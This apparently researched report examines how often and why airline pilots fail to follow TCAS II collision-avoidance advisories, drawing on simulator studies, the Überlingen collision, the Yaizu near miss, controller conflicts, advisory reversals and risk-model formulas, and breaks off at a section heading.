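The experiment used two rules for deciding when the other aircraft had become a threat. The simpler rule raised an alert when that aircraft entered a forbidden strip between the two approach paths, which is roughly how pilots had judged the danger in an earlier experiment. The other rule, developed at MIT, was more sophisticated, and its boundary changed shape with every update of the other aircraft's position. In each run, participants saw a basic display, one with the strip or one with the MIT boundary, and received no alerts, alerts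 from the strip rule or alerts from the MIT rule. Each of the 12 participants completed 36 runs, covering all nine combinations of display and alert in four traffic scenarios.

Without automatic alerts, participants' reactions moved significantly closer to whichever rule the display showed. The results with alerts were less clear:

- **Alerts from the strip rule:** participants reacted significantly closer to the time of the alert when the display showed either rule, including the one that did not match.
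- **Alerts from the MIT rule:** participants reacted fastest when the display showed the MIT boundary and were furthest from the alert when it showed the strip. Their reactions varied too much for these differences to be statistically significant.

The experiment is good evidence that people judge a threat by what the display shows. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that matching the display to the alert improves agreement, since a mismatched display also improved agreement in one condition. None of the participants was an airline pilot, and three had no flight experience. Even with the MIT boundary on the display, they did not consistently react well enough to avoid a collision.

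The mismatch does occur in airliners, however. Cleveland (2013), in *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display*, explains that the standard traffic display highlights nearby aircraft, those within 6 nautical miles and 1,200 feet vertically. TCAS II mainly assesses how soon two aircraft will meet. A jet approaching head-on from 12 miles away can therefore trigger an alert while a closer aircraft on a parallel course does not. The system's thresholds also change with altitude without any indication to the crew. One pilot complained in a safety report of being sent "into an airplane that is clearly descending".

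### Airline pilots in a simulator

In a more realistic set of experiments by Pritchett and Fleming, airline pilots flew a simulator with a full version of TCAS while an air traffic controller guided them through a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas–Fort Worth. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement. The pilots complied fully with the advisory in only 68% of runs.

The researchers tried three ways of improving this. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. This is evidence against the idea that pilots would comply if they could see the system's reasoning, though another display might do better. The finding deserves more weight than the 1997 result because it comes from airline pilots using the real advisory logic.

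Training worked better. Fleming and Pritchett (2015), in *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, report that most programmes present advisories as isolated events. Their programme used the full simulator to create situations in which the system and the controller gave conflicting information. In a study with 34 pilots, the training increased compliance in these situations. Trained pilots also started to comply sooner. The average share of an advisory's duration that pilots spent complying was already high and did not change significantly. Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS*, found that the programme also reduced overly aggressive manoeuvres, which have injured passengers and crew.

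The EUROCONTROL survey is consistent with this. Among pilots who described an advisory they had not followed, 58% said their simulator instructors warned them that an exercise would include an advisory, compared with 46% of pilots who had followed theirs. Surprise may be a useful part of the training, but airlines that give no warning may also train better in other ways.

The third measure was to let the autopilot fly the advisory. This removed much of the slow or imprecise flying and raised the rate of full compliance, but it greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots who disagreed with an advisory could still disconnect the autopilot. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reports that pilots let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. They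 generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and conflicted with the controller's instructions. According to *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016), pilots had also failed to comply in some of these situations when flying by hand.

Pilots are especially likely to disagree with a crossing advisory because it seems to send the aircraft towards the threat. EUROCONTROL describes an incident in which a Boeing 777 was descending to 4,000 feet as a business jet climbed towards the same altitude at 3,300 feet per minute. The 777's crew received an advisory to descend through the jet's altitude, and then another to descend faster. The captain believed this would bring the aircraft closer together, and the crew levelled off instead. The two aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart, with only 100 to 200 feet of vertical separation. Crews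 are unlikely to have practised this case, since only around 30% of the pilots surveyed had trained for crossing advisories.

### Unneeded alerts and trust

Many advisories concern aircraft that are in no danger of colliding. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 encounters that triggered advisories around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and southern California in 2008 and 2009. In 51% of them, both aircraft were flying level and 500 feet apart vertically. Including encounters in which aircraft were levelling off 500 feet apart brings the share to 66%.

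The cause is a mismatch between US separation rules and the alert threshold of TCAS II. Under the rules, 500 feet is the normal vertical distance between an aircraft flying on instruments under a controller's direction and one whose pilot navigates and avoids traffic by sight. TCAS II treats anything less than 600 feet as a possible conflict, so legally separated aircraft can trigger it if they pass close enough horizontally. A US safety plan, *Implementation Plan for TCAS RA Reduction (SE 187)* (2010), aimed to reduce these alerts.

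Pritchett and Hansman argue that alerts like these reduce pilots' trust, because pilots see a false alarm as a failure even when the system is working as designed. Some pilots get many of these alerts. Gallo and Tillotson report that advisories ranged from one in 550 flights at some American airports to one in 20 at others.

In 90% of the encounters behind the 51% figure, however, the system told the pilot only to monitor the vertical speed, which a pilot in level flight does by staying level. The figure therefore does not mean that half of all advisories ask for a pointless manoeuvre. Olszta and Olson defend these alerts on the grounds that, with 500 feet of vertical separation, a pilot would have very little time to react if either aircraft began to climb or descend towards the other.

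Pilots are most likely to fly climb and descend advisories badly, but a smaller share of these are unneeded than of other advisories. Climbs and descents made up about 15% of the advisories between aircraft with a standard vertical spacing of 500 or 1,000 feet. Such encounters were 73% of the total, and about 35% of all American advisories are climbs or descents, so roughly three in ten climb or descend advisories came from standard spacing. That is still often enough for pilots to learn that a command to climb does not always mean danger.

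There is little direct evidence that this experience lowers compliance. Only 6 of the 131 pilots in the survey said they did not trust the system. Distrust may also influence pilots who gave another reason, since someone who has seen many harmless alerts may be quicker to conclude that the traffic in sight is no threat. Testing this would require linking each pilot's past alerts to later responses, which is not possible with the American radar records because they are de-identified.

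### Alerts without an aircraft

On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received advisories about aircraft that did not exist. The faulty alerts affected at least a dozen flights and caused some to abort their landings, according to a report in Air Freight News. A month earlier, a collision near the same airport had killed 67 people.

Official accounts differ on who was responsible for the alerts. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*, Senator Ted Cruz blames the Secret Service and the Navy for improperly testing anti-drone equipment. He says the Navy was apparently using the same radio band as TCAS, despite earlier warnings from the FAA. AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports the Secret Service's reply that it "did not conduct any drone system testing"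 in the area that day. But House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter about the alerts that the FAA had found the Secret Service operating a counter-drone system outside the agreed requirements. Both statements could be true if the Secret Service was using the equipment rather than testing it.

From the cockpit, a false advisory of this kind looks the same as a real one about an aircraft the crew has not spotted. Crews who broke off a landing to follow one responded correctly to bad information. A pilot who ignored such an advisory because the sky looked empty would have been right in these cases, but the same habit would be dangerous when the aircraft is real.

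### When a pilot may be right to hold course

A pilot can have information that TCAS II lacks, such as signs that a small aircraft ahead is about to turn away. A pilot who has that aircraft in clear view may reasonably judge that a sudden climb would achieve nothing, or would create a conflict with another aircraft. According to Gallo and Tillotson, the FAA's advisory circular at the time allowed pilots not to respond if they had the correct aircraft in sight and could stay safely clear of it. ICAO's international procedures make no such exception, so the same refusal could be permitted under the FAA's guidance and still violate ICAO's. A radar study would count it as non-compliance in either case.

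Nearness to the ground can also be a good reason not to follow an advisory. In another incident from the EUROCONTROL study, a regional jet had broken off its landing and was flying level at 1,800 feet when an Airbus took off and climbed towards it. The jet's crew received an advisory to descend. The pilot could see the Airbus and chose to turn behind it instead, judging that descending so close to the terrain was the greater risk. The Airbus crew followed their own advisory to climb, and the closest recorded distance was 0.17 nautical miles horizontally and 260 feet vertically. The pilot's decision is defensible, though the system already suppresses "descend" advisories below about 1,100 feet above the ground.

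A pilot who departs from an advisory because the other aircraft is in sight may be watching the wrong one. The traffic display is little help in telling aircraft apart, because its bearings can be off by about 10 degrees, which is half a mile at a distance of 3 nautical miles. Gallo and Tillotson describe a business jet on final approach near Fort Worth that received an advisory to descend but levelled off instead. It passed within 500 feet horizontally and 25 feet vertically of a small aircraft, a near mid-air collision by the standard definition. They think the crew had probably either not seen the small aircraft or mistaken another one for it.

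Even when pilots see the right aircraft, they can misjudge its altitude or whether it is climbing or descending. EUROCONTROL describes a regional airliner whose crew could see an ultralight during an approach. When the system told them to climb, the pilot thought the ultralight was already above them and decided to pass beneath it. It was 200 feet below. The airliner descended through the ultralight's altitude, and the two passed about 430 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In a similar case, the crew of a business jet ignored an advisory to climb because they could see a Cessna ahead, but they did not realise that it was descending too. The aircraft passed at the same altitude, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the advisory would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

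These cases show that refusing an advisory on the basis of what the pilot sees can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. Investigators study encounters in which aircraft came too close together, and there is little record of pilots who held course and were right. Gallo and Tillotson note that non-response is a common factor in close passes, but it is also common in American encounters generally, so its frequency in close passes alone does not establish how much it adds to the risk.

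Refusals are not spread evenly over encounters, so a risk estimate cannot represent their effect with a single response probability for every encounter. If pilots judge well, they mostly refuse advisories they did not need, and the loss of protection is smaller than the compliance rate suggests. If they are most often deceived when the other aircraft is climbing or descending towards them, they refuse some of the advisories they need most, and the loss could be larger.

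## What happens when the advisory and the controller disagree?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, and both units worked as designed. The Boeing's crew received an advisory to descend, and the Tupolev's crew received one to climb. But an air traffic controller had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended.

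### The last minute over Überlingen

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radio recordings and data stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The Boeing, a freighter with two pilots, was flying north towards Brussels. The Tupolev was flying west towards Barcelona with 69 people on board. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles.

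A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, which management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen and cut the direct telephone lines. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, on another radio frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

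| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory, about 10 nautical miles apart. |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The message takes almost 8 seconds. |
| 36 | As the Tupolev starts down, its TCAS II issues "climb, climb" and the Boeing's issues "descend, descend". |
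| 34 | The Boeing's captain disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that the system says "climb". The instructor in command replies, "He is guiding us down." |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. |
| 22 | The Boeing's crew receive "increase descent" and comply. |
| 20 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is at two o'clock, at 36,000 feet. It is at ten o'clock and already descending. |
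| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear them. |
| 8 | The Tupolev's crew receive "increase climb". The copilot speaks up again, but the descent continues. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft on their traffic display for more than a minute, had seen it outside, and knew that it was at their altitude, so the advisory did not surprise them. The controller's instruction seemed to deal with a danger they had already recognised. The BFU assumes that they would have followed the advisory if the controller had not spoken first. It suggests that the instructor may have trusted controllers more than the system, doubted that an advisory could override a controller, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. Only a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight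 questioned the descent.

If the advisory had come eight seconds earlier, the same crew might well have followed it. Their response depended on whether the advisory or the controller's instruction came first, and a fixed response probability for each crew does not capture this.

The controller, meanwhile, had no way of knowing that his instruction contradicted an advisory. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and until 8 seconds before the collision it showed the Boeing within the normal tolerance of 36,000 feet. The Boeing's crew could have alerted him to the mistake, but 23 seconds passed before they were able to report their advisory. The captain was alone at the controls when it came because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, and the controller's own conversation with the Tupolev was keeping the radio frequency busy. When the crew did report, their call coincided with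 one from the Airbus on the controller's other frequency.

### How one crew's compliance made the other's descent fatal

The BFU cites a EUROCONTROL simulation in which the original advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The Tupolev's descent would also have been harmless if the Boeing's crew had ignored their advisory, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

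A rough calculation shows the pattern. Suppose that two aircraft are at the same altitude, 36 seconds from meeting, and that a pilot who moves does so as the standard pilot model assumes, reaching 1,500 feet per minute. Each manoeuvre then changes the altitude by roughly 750 feet. The vertical distances when they meet are:

| | Boeing descends, as advised | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as advised** | 1,500 feet | 750 feet |
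| **Tupolev stays level** | 750 feet | 0 feet |
| **Tupolev descends, against its advisory** | 0 feet | 750 feet |

If one crew does not respond to its advisory, the separation its manoeuvre would have added is lost, but the other crew can still open a gap by following its own advisory. If one crew manoeuvres against its advisory, it also cancels the separation the other crew adds. Each crew's manoeuvre is therefore safe only if the other crew does not manoeuvre against its advisory.

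A simple risk model could miss this completely. Suppose it assumes that each crew follows its advisory with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise holds its course. The aircraft then stay at the same altitude only if both crews fail to act. Now let c be the probability that one crew obeys a controller's instruction to go in the opposite direction. In those encounters, the aircraft stay together if the other crew complies:

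P(same altitude) = (1 − c) × (1 − p)² + c × p

Without a controller in the model, the probability is 4% when p is 80% and 0.25% when p is 95%. With a controller and c at 5%, the corresponding probabilities are 7.8% and 5%. The same improvement in compliance therefore reduces the risk by a factor of sixteen in the first model but by only about a third in the second. Even if every other crew complies, the probability is still 5%, because each crew sent the wrong way meets a crew that follows its advisory.

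These values are illustrative, and the formula leaves out later advisories and last-second avoidance by eye. In the European radar data, pilots flew a few percent of climb and descend advisories in the opposite direction. This gives a rough idea of the scale, but the data do not show how many of those pilots were obeying a controller. An average over all encounters might also be too low for the dangerous ones, because controllers usually give urgent instructions when aircraft really are getting too close, which is also when the advisories matter most.

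### Why the two instructions conflicted

The controller's instruction and the TCAS II advisories were based on unrelated factors. The Tupolev's flight plan data already showed a later descent to 35,000 feet, so the natural choice for the controller was to send it down. TCAS II directed the Boeing to descend because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, and the software avoids making aircraft cross each other's altitude. If the Tupolev had been lower by the same margin, TCAS II would probably have directed it to descend, as the controller did.

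The timing of the controller's instruction also mattered. If it had come 15 seconds earlier, the Tupolev would already have been well below the Boeing when the software compared the options, and the software would probably have advised the Tupolev to keep descending. The danger is therefore greatest when a controller intervenes in the last few seconds before the advisory, when the crew have accepted the instruction but the aircraft has barely started to climb or descend.

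The countries involved in the investigation disagreed about what else the crews could have done. Their statements are in the appendices, published with the BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not climb because they were already at 35,500 feet and had heard about traffic above them. This does not explain their first decision, because according to the TCAS data, the Tupolev was still close to 36,000 feet when the advisory came and passed 35,500 feet about 20 seconds later.

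Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, since they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. The Boeing's voice recorder did pick up those messages. But the Boeing's crew would have had to connect an unfamiliar call sign with the aircraft on their display, work out that the other crew were disobeying an advisory, and then disobey their own, all in about half a minute. The BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly.

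Switzerland wanted the report to list the Tupolev's failure to level off at 35,000 feet as a cause. But given the Boeing's recorded path, levelling off at exactly 35,000 feet would have left the two aircraft only about 110 feet apart vertically.

### What the manuals and training said

In July 2002, pilots could find guidance on following advisories in several documents, but it was inconsistent. The BFU's report compares them:

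| Document | Guidance |
|---|---|
| ICAO's operating procedures | Advisories assist pilots, who keep full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict. There is no rule for a contradictory instruction from a controller. |
| ICAO's Annex 10 | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, especially when both aircraft have the system. This appears in a volume of mainly technical specifications. |
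| Training leaflet from the Joint Aviation Authorities, a European regulators' group (1998) | If an advisory and a controller's instruction conflict, follow the advisory. The leaflet did not bind either airline. |
| Manufacturer's guide for pilots | The system is a "backup" to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with their clearance, except in an emergency. |
| Tupolev's operations manual | Looking out and carrying out controllers' instructions are the most important ways to avoid a collision. Manoeuvres against an advisory are prohibited. |
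| Boeing operator's manual | Follow the advisory immediately and never manoeuvre against it. Disregard it only after positively identifying the other aircraft and when there is clearly no need to change course. |

The Tupolev's crew therefore had a manual that gave the controller priority but also prohibited what he had told them to do. In one translation in the BFU's report, the prohibition is that crews must not "initiate" a contrary manoeuvre, which pilots who had already begun to descend could have read as not applying to them. The BFU later recommended closing this gap with a rule that pilots must neither manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory nor maintain a vertical speed in that direction.

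Training had also not prepared either crew for conflicting instructions. The Boeing's pilots had practised advisories in a simulator, but never while a controller told them to do the opposite. The Tupolev's pilots had completed a course with 40 hours of theory and 8 hours of practical work, but no simulator sessions, and their airline knew of no earlier advisory on any of their flights. Russia did not require TCAS II on domestic flights, so the crew had little operational experience with it.

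The BFU listed the inconsistent rules among the underlying causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich. This seems right. The instructor's choice was wrong given how the system works, but it followed from a reasonable reading of part of his manual.

### The warning from Yaizu

Almost the same thing had happened in Japan 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo while one of the airline's DC-10s approached at 37,000 feet. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller noticed the conflict and meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, but gave the order to the 747 instead. TCAS II then issued a climb advisory to the 747 and a descend advisory to the DC-10. Jeziorski reports that the 747's captain kept descending, while the DC-10's captain took control to follow the advisory to descend.

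The aircraft narrowly missed each other near the city of Yaizu. Press reports put the distance at about 10 metres, but investigators estimated 20 to 60 metres vertically and 105 to 165 metres horizontally. SKYbrary's summary, *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, credits the 747's crew with preventing the collision, while Fullbrook (2002) credits the pilot of the DC-10. The 747's sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on board.

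The Yaizu encounter happened in mid-afternoon, when a pilot could see the other aircraft well enough to swerve. Neither crew over Überlingen could judge the other aircraft's altitude or path by eye, because it was dark. The Boeing's captain pushed his controls fully forward about two seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's pilot pulled back hard about a second later, but both acted too late to prevent it.

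The main facts about Yaizu were public a year before Überlingen. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) describes a climbing 747 that followed a controller's order to descend and kept descending after its warning system issued an advisory to climb. Anyone who knew that the system coordinates its advice could have foreseen that this might happen again. European regulators had already published the correct guidance in 1998, in the leaflet that did not bind either airline.

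Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission dated its final report, *航空事故調査報告書* (2002), 12 July, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen. The investigators asked for international rules giving advisories precedence over controllers. Publishing this recommendation a few weeks earlier would probably not have prevented the collision, because ICAO took more than a year to change its rules even after 71 people had died. An urgent notice to airlines in early 2001 might have had a better chance.

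### The rule that the advisory prevails

In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow an advisory whether a contrary instruction comes before, during or after it. Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* reports that ICAO changed its rules accordingly in November 2003. The change settled the question that the Tupolev's manual had left open. It also gives each crew more reason to expect the other to comply.

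Some pilots evidently still followed the controller over the advisory, as the Tupolev crew had, long after the rule became clear. In EUROCONTROL's 2017 survey, a few pilots gave a contrary instruction from a controller as their reason for not following an advisory. The same study describes seven example incidents, and in three of them the crew followed a controller instead of the advisory. The examples were chosen to illustrate different kinds of failure, so three in seven is not an estimate of how often this happens.

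Disagreements between the advisory and the controller can have severe consequences, even if they are rare. EUROCONTROL examined 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route. Air traffic control resolved 49 of them, and 37 of the others either ended with a TCAS response or never came within the system's range. In three of the remaining four, the aircraft missed each other by luck. In two of the seven events in the most severe category, a crew did not follow an advisory. The figures do not show whether these crews were obeying a controller or had other reasons.

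We cannot tell how much the rule reduced the problem without comparable figures from before 2003. The Dallas–Fort Worth simulator experiments suggest that a clear rule is not enough without training in exactly this situation. EUROCONTROL evidently thinks pilots still need to be reminded to follow the advisory. Its bulletin *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), published 21 years after the event, calls this the most important lesson.

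### Reversing the advisory of the crew that complies

The version of TCAS II on both aircraft, 7.0, could already reverse an advisory during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This condition was meant to prevent too many reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Over Überlingen, the two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, so the system never issued a reversal. It told the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster, and both instructions still relied on the Tupolev's crew to comply.

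Engineers had developed a modification, CP 112, before the accident. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with it, the system reversed the advisories, and the aircraft passed safely as long as the Boeing's crew followed their new advisory.

Version 7.1 detects when an aircraft is not responding correctly and reverses the complying crew's advisory. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's crew would have heard "climb, climb NOW", and the Tupolev's crew, who had disobeyed their original advisory, would have been advised to maintain their vertical speed.

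The limits on when version 7.1 can do this would have left a window of 22 seconds over Überlingen, from 10 seconds after the first advisory until 4 seconds before the collision. A reversal near the end of that window would have achieved almost nothing. Suppose both aircraft are descending together at 1,800 feet per minute, and one pilot responds to a reversal exactly as the standard model assumes, after 2.5 seconds and at 0.35 g. The vertical distance when they meet depends on how early the reversal comes:

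| Time left when the reversal comes | Vertical distance |
|---|---|
| 26 seconds | About 1,150 feet |
| 10 seconds | About 280 feet |
| 4 seconds | About 13 feet |

A reversal also depends on the disobedient crew continuing as before. If the Tupolev's instructor had changed his mind and begun to climb as the Boeing's crew received their reversal, both aircraft would have been climbing, at least until the Tupolev's crew reacted to their own new advisory. This was a real possibility, since the Tupolev's pilot briefly pulled back on the controls six seconds after the first advisory, although the BFU thinks he was probably just adjusting the descent. The 10-second wait reduces this risk but does not remove it.

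The modification is a clear improvement for this type of encounter, but there is very little operational evidence of how well it works. The European radar study found only five reversals, and pilots flew many of the demanding second advisories badly. A safety case should therefore not assume that a reversal will always prevent a collision.

### Showing advisories to controllers

Controllers could avoid contradicting advisories if they knew about them. EUROCONTROL's *Study of Latency of RA Downlink* (2007) explains that a controller normally learns of an advisory only from the pilot's report or an unexpected change of altitude, which can come many seconds after the advisory. It describes contrary instructions as frequent. The study appeared more than three years after the rule change, which gave pilots a clear order of precedence but gave controllers no new information.

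The study modelled a system in which the aircraft sends each advisory to the ground, where it appears on the controller's screen. The model included the time pilots take to react and report, how often the radio frequency is busy, and how long controllers need to notice and understand the new information. Preliminary results suggest that controllers would learn of advisories much sooner, and soon enough in critical situations to avoid interfering. The BFU had also recommended developing such a system.

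Showing the advisories on the controller's screen might have prevented his second instruction over Überlingen, but not his first, which he finished just as the advisories appeared. He repeated the instruction seven seconds later. The refresh times in the BFU's report imply that his screen updated about three seconds before he did so, which would have given him about three seconds to notice the advisory, understand it and stop himself. Even if he had still repeated the instruction, the advisory would have given him a reason to keep watching the two aircraft. Instead, once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

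There are also good arguments against showing advisories to controllers. An advisory on the screen shows what the system has told the pilot to do, but the European radar data show that pilots often do something else. After seeing a "climb" advisory, a controller might assume that the aircraft was climbing and give other pilots dangerously wrong information. A controller who saw that a pilot was not complying might be tempted to issue another instruction.

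Showing advisories to controllers also raises a problem of responsibility. Under the ICAO procedures that the BFU quotes, controllers must not try to change an aircraft's flight path once the pilot has reported a manoeuvre in response to an advisory. They stop being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others when it leaves its clearance to follow the advisory. If an advisory appears on the screen but the pilot has neither reported it nor changed course, the controller is still responsible for the aircraft but has good reason not to instruct it. Any display of advisories therefore needs a rule for this interval. The safest rule is probably for controllers to stop giving the aircraft vertical instructions as soon as an advisory appears, and to treat its altitude as unknown until the radar or the pilot confirms what it is doing.

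## How much protection is lost when pilots respond differently from the model?

A pilot who starts a full climb a second or two late keeps most of the protection that an advisory offers, but one who does not respond at all loses far more of it. In one set of simulations with TCAS II, near mid-air collisions were at least five times as frequent when one crew ignored its advisories as when both crews responded. The loss also depends on which advisories pilots ignore.

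### Late and weak responses

Suppose an aircraft is in level flight and another is approaching at the same altitude. The pilot receives a "climb" advisory 15 seconds before the two meet, which is about the shortest warning TCAS II normally gives. Once the aircraft has settled into a steady climb, the height it has gained is:

height = v × (T − d − v/(2a))

Here T is the time since the advisory, d the pilot's delay, v the climb rate and a the acceleration. At 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and 0.25 g, the last term is 1.56 seconds. With the standard 5-second delay, the aircraft gains 25 × (15 − 5 − 1.56) = 211 feet by 15 seconds after the advisory. With a 10-second delay, it gains 25 × (15 − 10 − 1.56) = 86 feet, which is below the 100-foot vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision. If the aircraft are also within 500 feet of each other horizontally and the other crew does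 nothing, the extra five seconds turn a miss into a near mid-air collision.

The same formula shows what happens when a pilot responds on time but climbs too gently:

| Response to the climb advisory | Height gained after 15 seconds | Height gained after 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 5-second delay, 1,500 feet per minute | 211 feet | 461 feet |
| Late: 10-second delay, 1,500 feet per minute | 86 feet | 336 feet |
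| Weak: 5-second delay, 750 feet per minute | 115 feet | 240 feet |

Each second of delay reduces the height gained by 25 feet, however early the warning comes. A weak climb reduces it by a share of the total, so the loss grows with time. After 15 seconds the weak response is slightly better than the late one, but after 25 seconds it is almost 100 feet worse. An earlier warning would therefore help pilots who respond late more than those who respond weakly. In the European radar data, a weak response was the most common fault in climbs and descents.

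The other crew can make up for much of this. If they descend as the standard model assumes while the first pilot climbs 10 seconds late, the aircraft pass about 297 feet apart. Delay is most dangerous when the other aircraft has no TCAS or its crew does not respond. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that delay or reluctance could "significantly decrease or negate the protection afforded by TCAS". It also says that a crew that does not respond is, in effect, taking over responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft.

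### The usual formula for non-response

Risk estimates usually deal with non-response by means of a response probability, R. Analysts simulate a set of encounters with both pilots following every advisory, then simulate it again with one of the two ignoring them all. They mix the two probabilities of a near mid-air collision:

P(R) = R × P(all respond) + (1 − R) × P(one pilot does not respond)

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* explains what analysts accept when they use this formula:

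- A pilot follows every advisory in an encounter or none of them.
- A pilot who responds always does so with the standard delay and acceleration.
- The two pilots never both fail to respond.

The last case, in which neither pilot responds, is the most serious. The system then provides no protection, and the formula has no term for this case.

### Simulating pilots who vary

The formula is one example of a wider habit of leaving chance out of the simulations. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, observed that validation studies simulated huge numbers of different encounters but allowed little to vary within each one. In practice, errors in altitude and range measurements mean that the same two flight paths can produce different advisories, and pilots respond differently to the same advisory.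 Stroeve and colleagues built a simulation tool that draws both the measurement errors and the pilot responses at random. They also argued that copying the designers' probability models is not enough for an independent test.

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* used this tool to test the assumptions about pilots. Its main results come from four sets of 50,000 artificial encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody intervened. The sets differ in whether the aircraft turn and whether they change vertical speed. The study ran each encounter 20 times with different random errors, for a million runs per set. Both aircraft carried the same system, either TCAS II or a development version of its optimised successor, ACAS Xa.

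The pilots came in several versions:

- **Standard:** both pilots respond exactly as in the standard pilot model.
- **Variable:** both always respond, but their delays and accelerations vary around the standard values, with standard deviations of 1.5 seconds and 0.04 g.
- **One absent:** one pilot follows the standard model and the other never responds.
- **Stubborn:** each pilot has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory, and one who ignores it also ignores all later ones. Timing varies as above.
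- **Adaptable:** each pilot again has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory, but one who does so has a 90% chance of following the next. A pilot who followed the first has a 95% chance of following the next.

The table shows how many near mid-air collisions remained with TCAS II per 1,000 encounters. The last column is calculated from the mixing formula, with R at 90%.

| Flight paths | Standard | Variable | One absent | Adaptable | Stubborn | Mixing formula |
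|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.001 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| With turns | 2.1 | 2.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 2.9 |
| With changes of vertical speed | 1.8 | 2.3 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| With both | 3.9 | 4.6 | 33.3 | 7.6 | 19.5 | 6.9 |

Variation in timing increased near mid-air collisions only modestly, by 13% to 30%, except on straight paths, where they were extremely rare in both versions. This is somewhat reassuring about the spread of delays recorded on board European aircraft. But the simulated pilots accelerated at the standard rate on average, while the recorded pilots mostly accelerated more gently. The study also varied only the delay and the acceleration, so it did not test pilots who climb at only half the advised rate.

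Stubborn pilots reduced protection far more, mostly in encounters where neither pilot responded. If each pilot ignores advisories 10% of the time, independently of the other, both do so in 1% of encounters, which alone accounts for 10 near mid-air collisions per 1,000 encounters. On straight paths, these collisions make up nearly all the risk, and the mixing formula underestimates the risk by a factor of about 23. In the most complicated encounters, it still underestimates the risk by a factor of almost three.

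Part of the gap arises because two pilots have two chances to fail, so at least one ignores the advisories in 19% of encounters. Putting 19% into the formula in place of 10% raises the estimate for straight paths only to 0.9 per 1,000, which is still about a twelfth of the simulated figure. Adding the missing case removes nearly all the error:

P = R² × P(both respond) + 2R(1 − R) × P(one responds) + (1 − R)² × P(neither responds)

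With R at 90% and the last probability set to 1, the corrected formula gives 10.9, 13.6, 15.3 and 19.2 per 1,000 for the four sets, close to the simulated 11.1, 13.4, 16.3 and 19.5. The correction can be made without new simulations by adding the term that the usual formula omits.

The risk with adaptable pilots was between about a tenth and two-fifths of the risk with stubborn ones. According to the study, adaptable pilots are more realistic because European pilots complied better with later advisories than with first ones. But most of those later advisories were only instructions to level off, so assuming a 90% chance of recovery in a deteriorating encounter is optimistic. It may be safer to assume stubborn pilots until there is better evidence.

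The 10% rate of non-response is also uncertain. It is close to the European figure across all types of advisory, but the rate for climbs and descents was higher. It was 27% in Europe, counting opposite responses, and 38% in the American data, excluding parallel approaches. If the two pilots act independently, both would fail to follow their advisories in about 7% of encounters at the European rate and 14% at the American one. The simulated pilots never avoid each other by eye, so these figures do not predict how often aircraft would nearly collide, but they do show that the result depends heavily on the non-response rate.

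### One absent pilot and the choice of system

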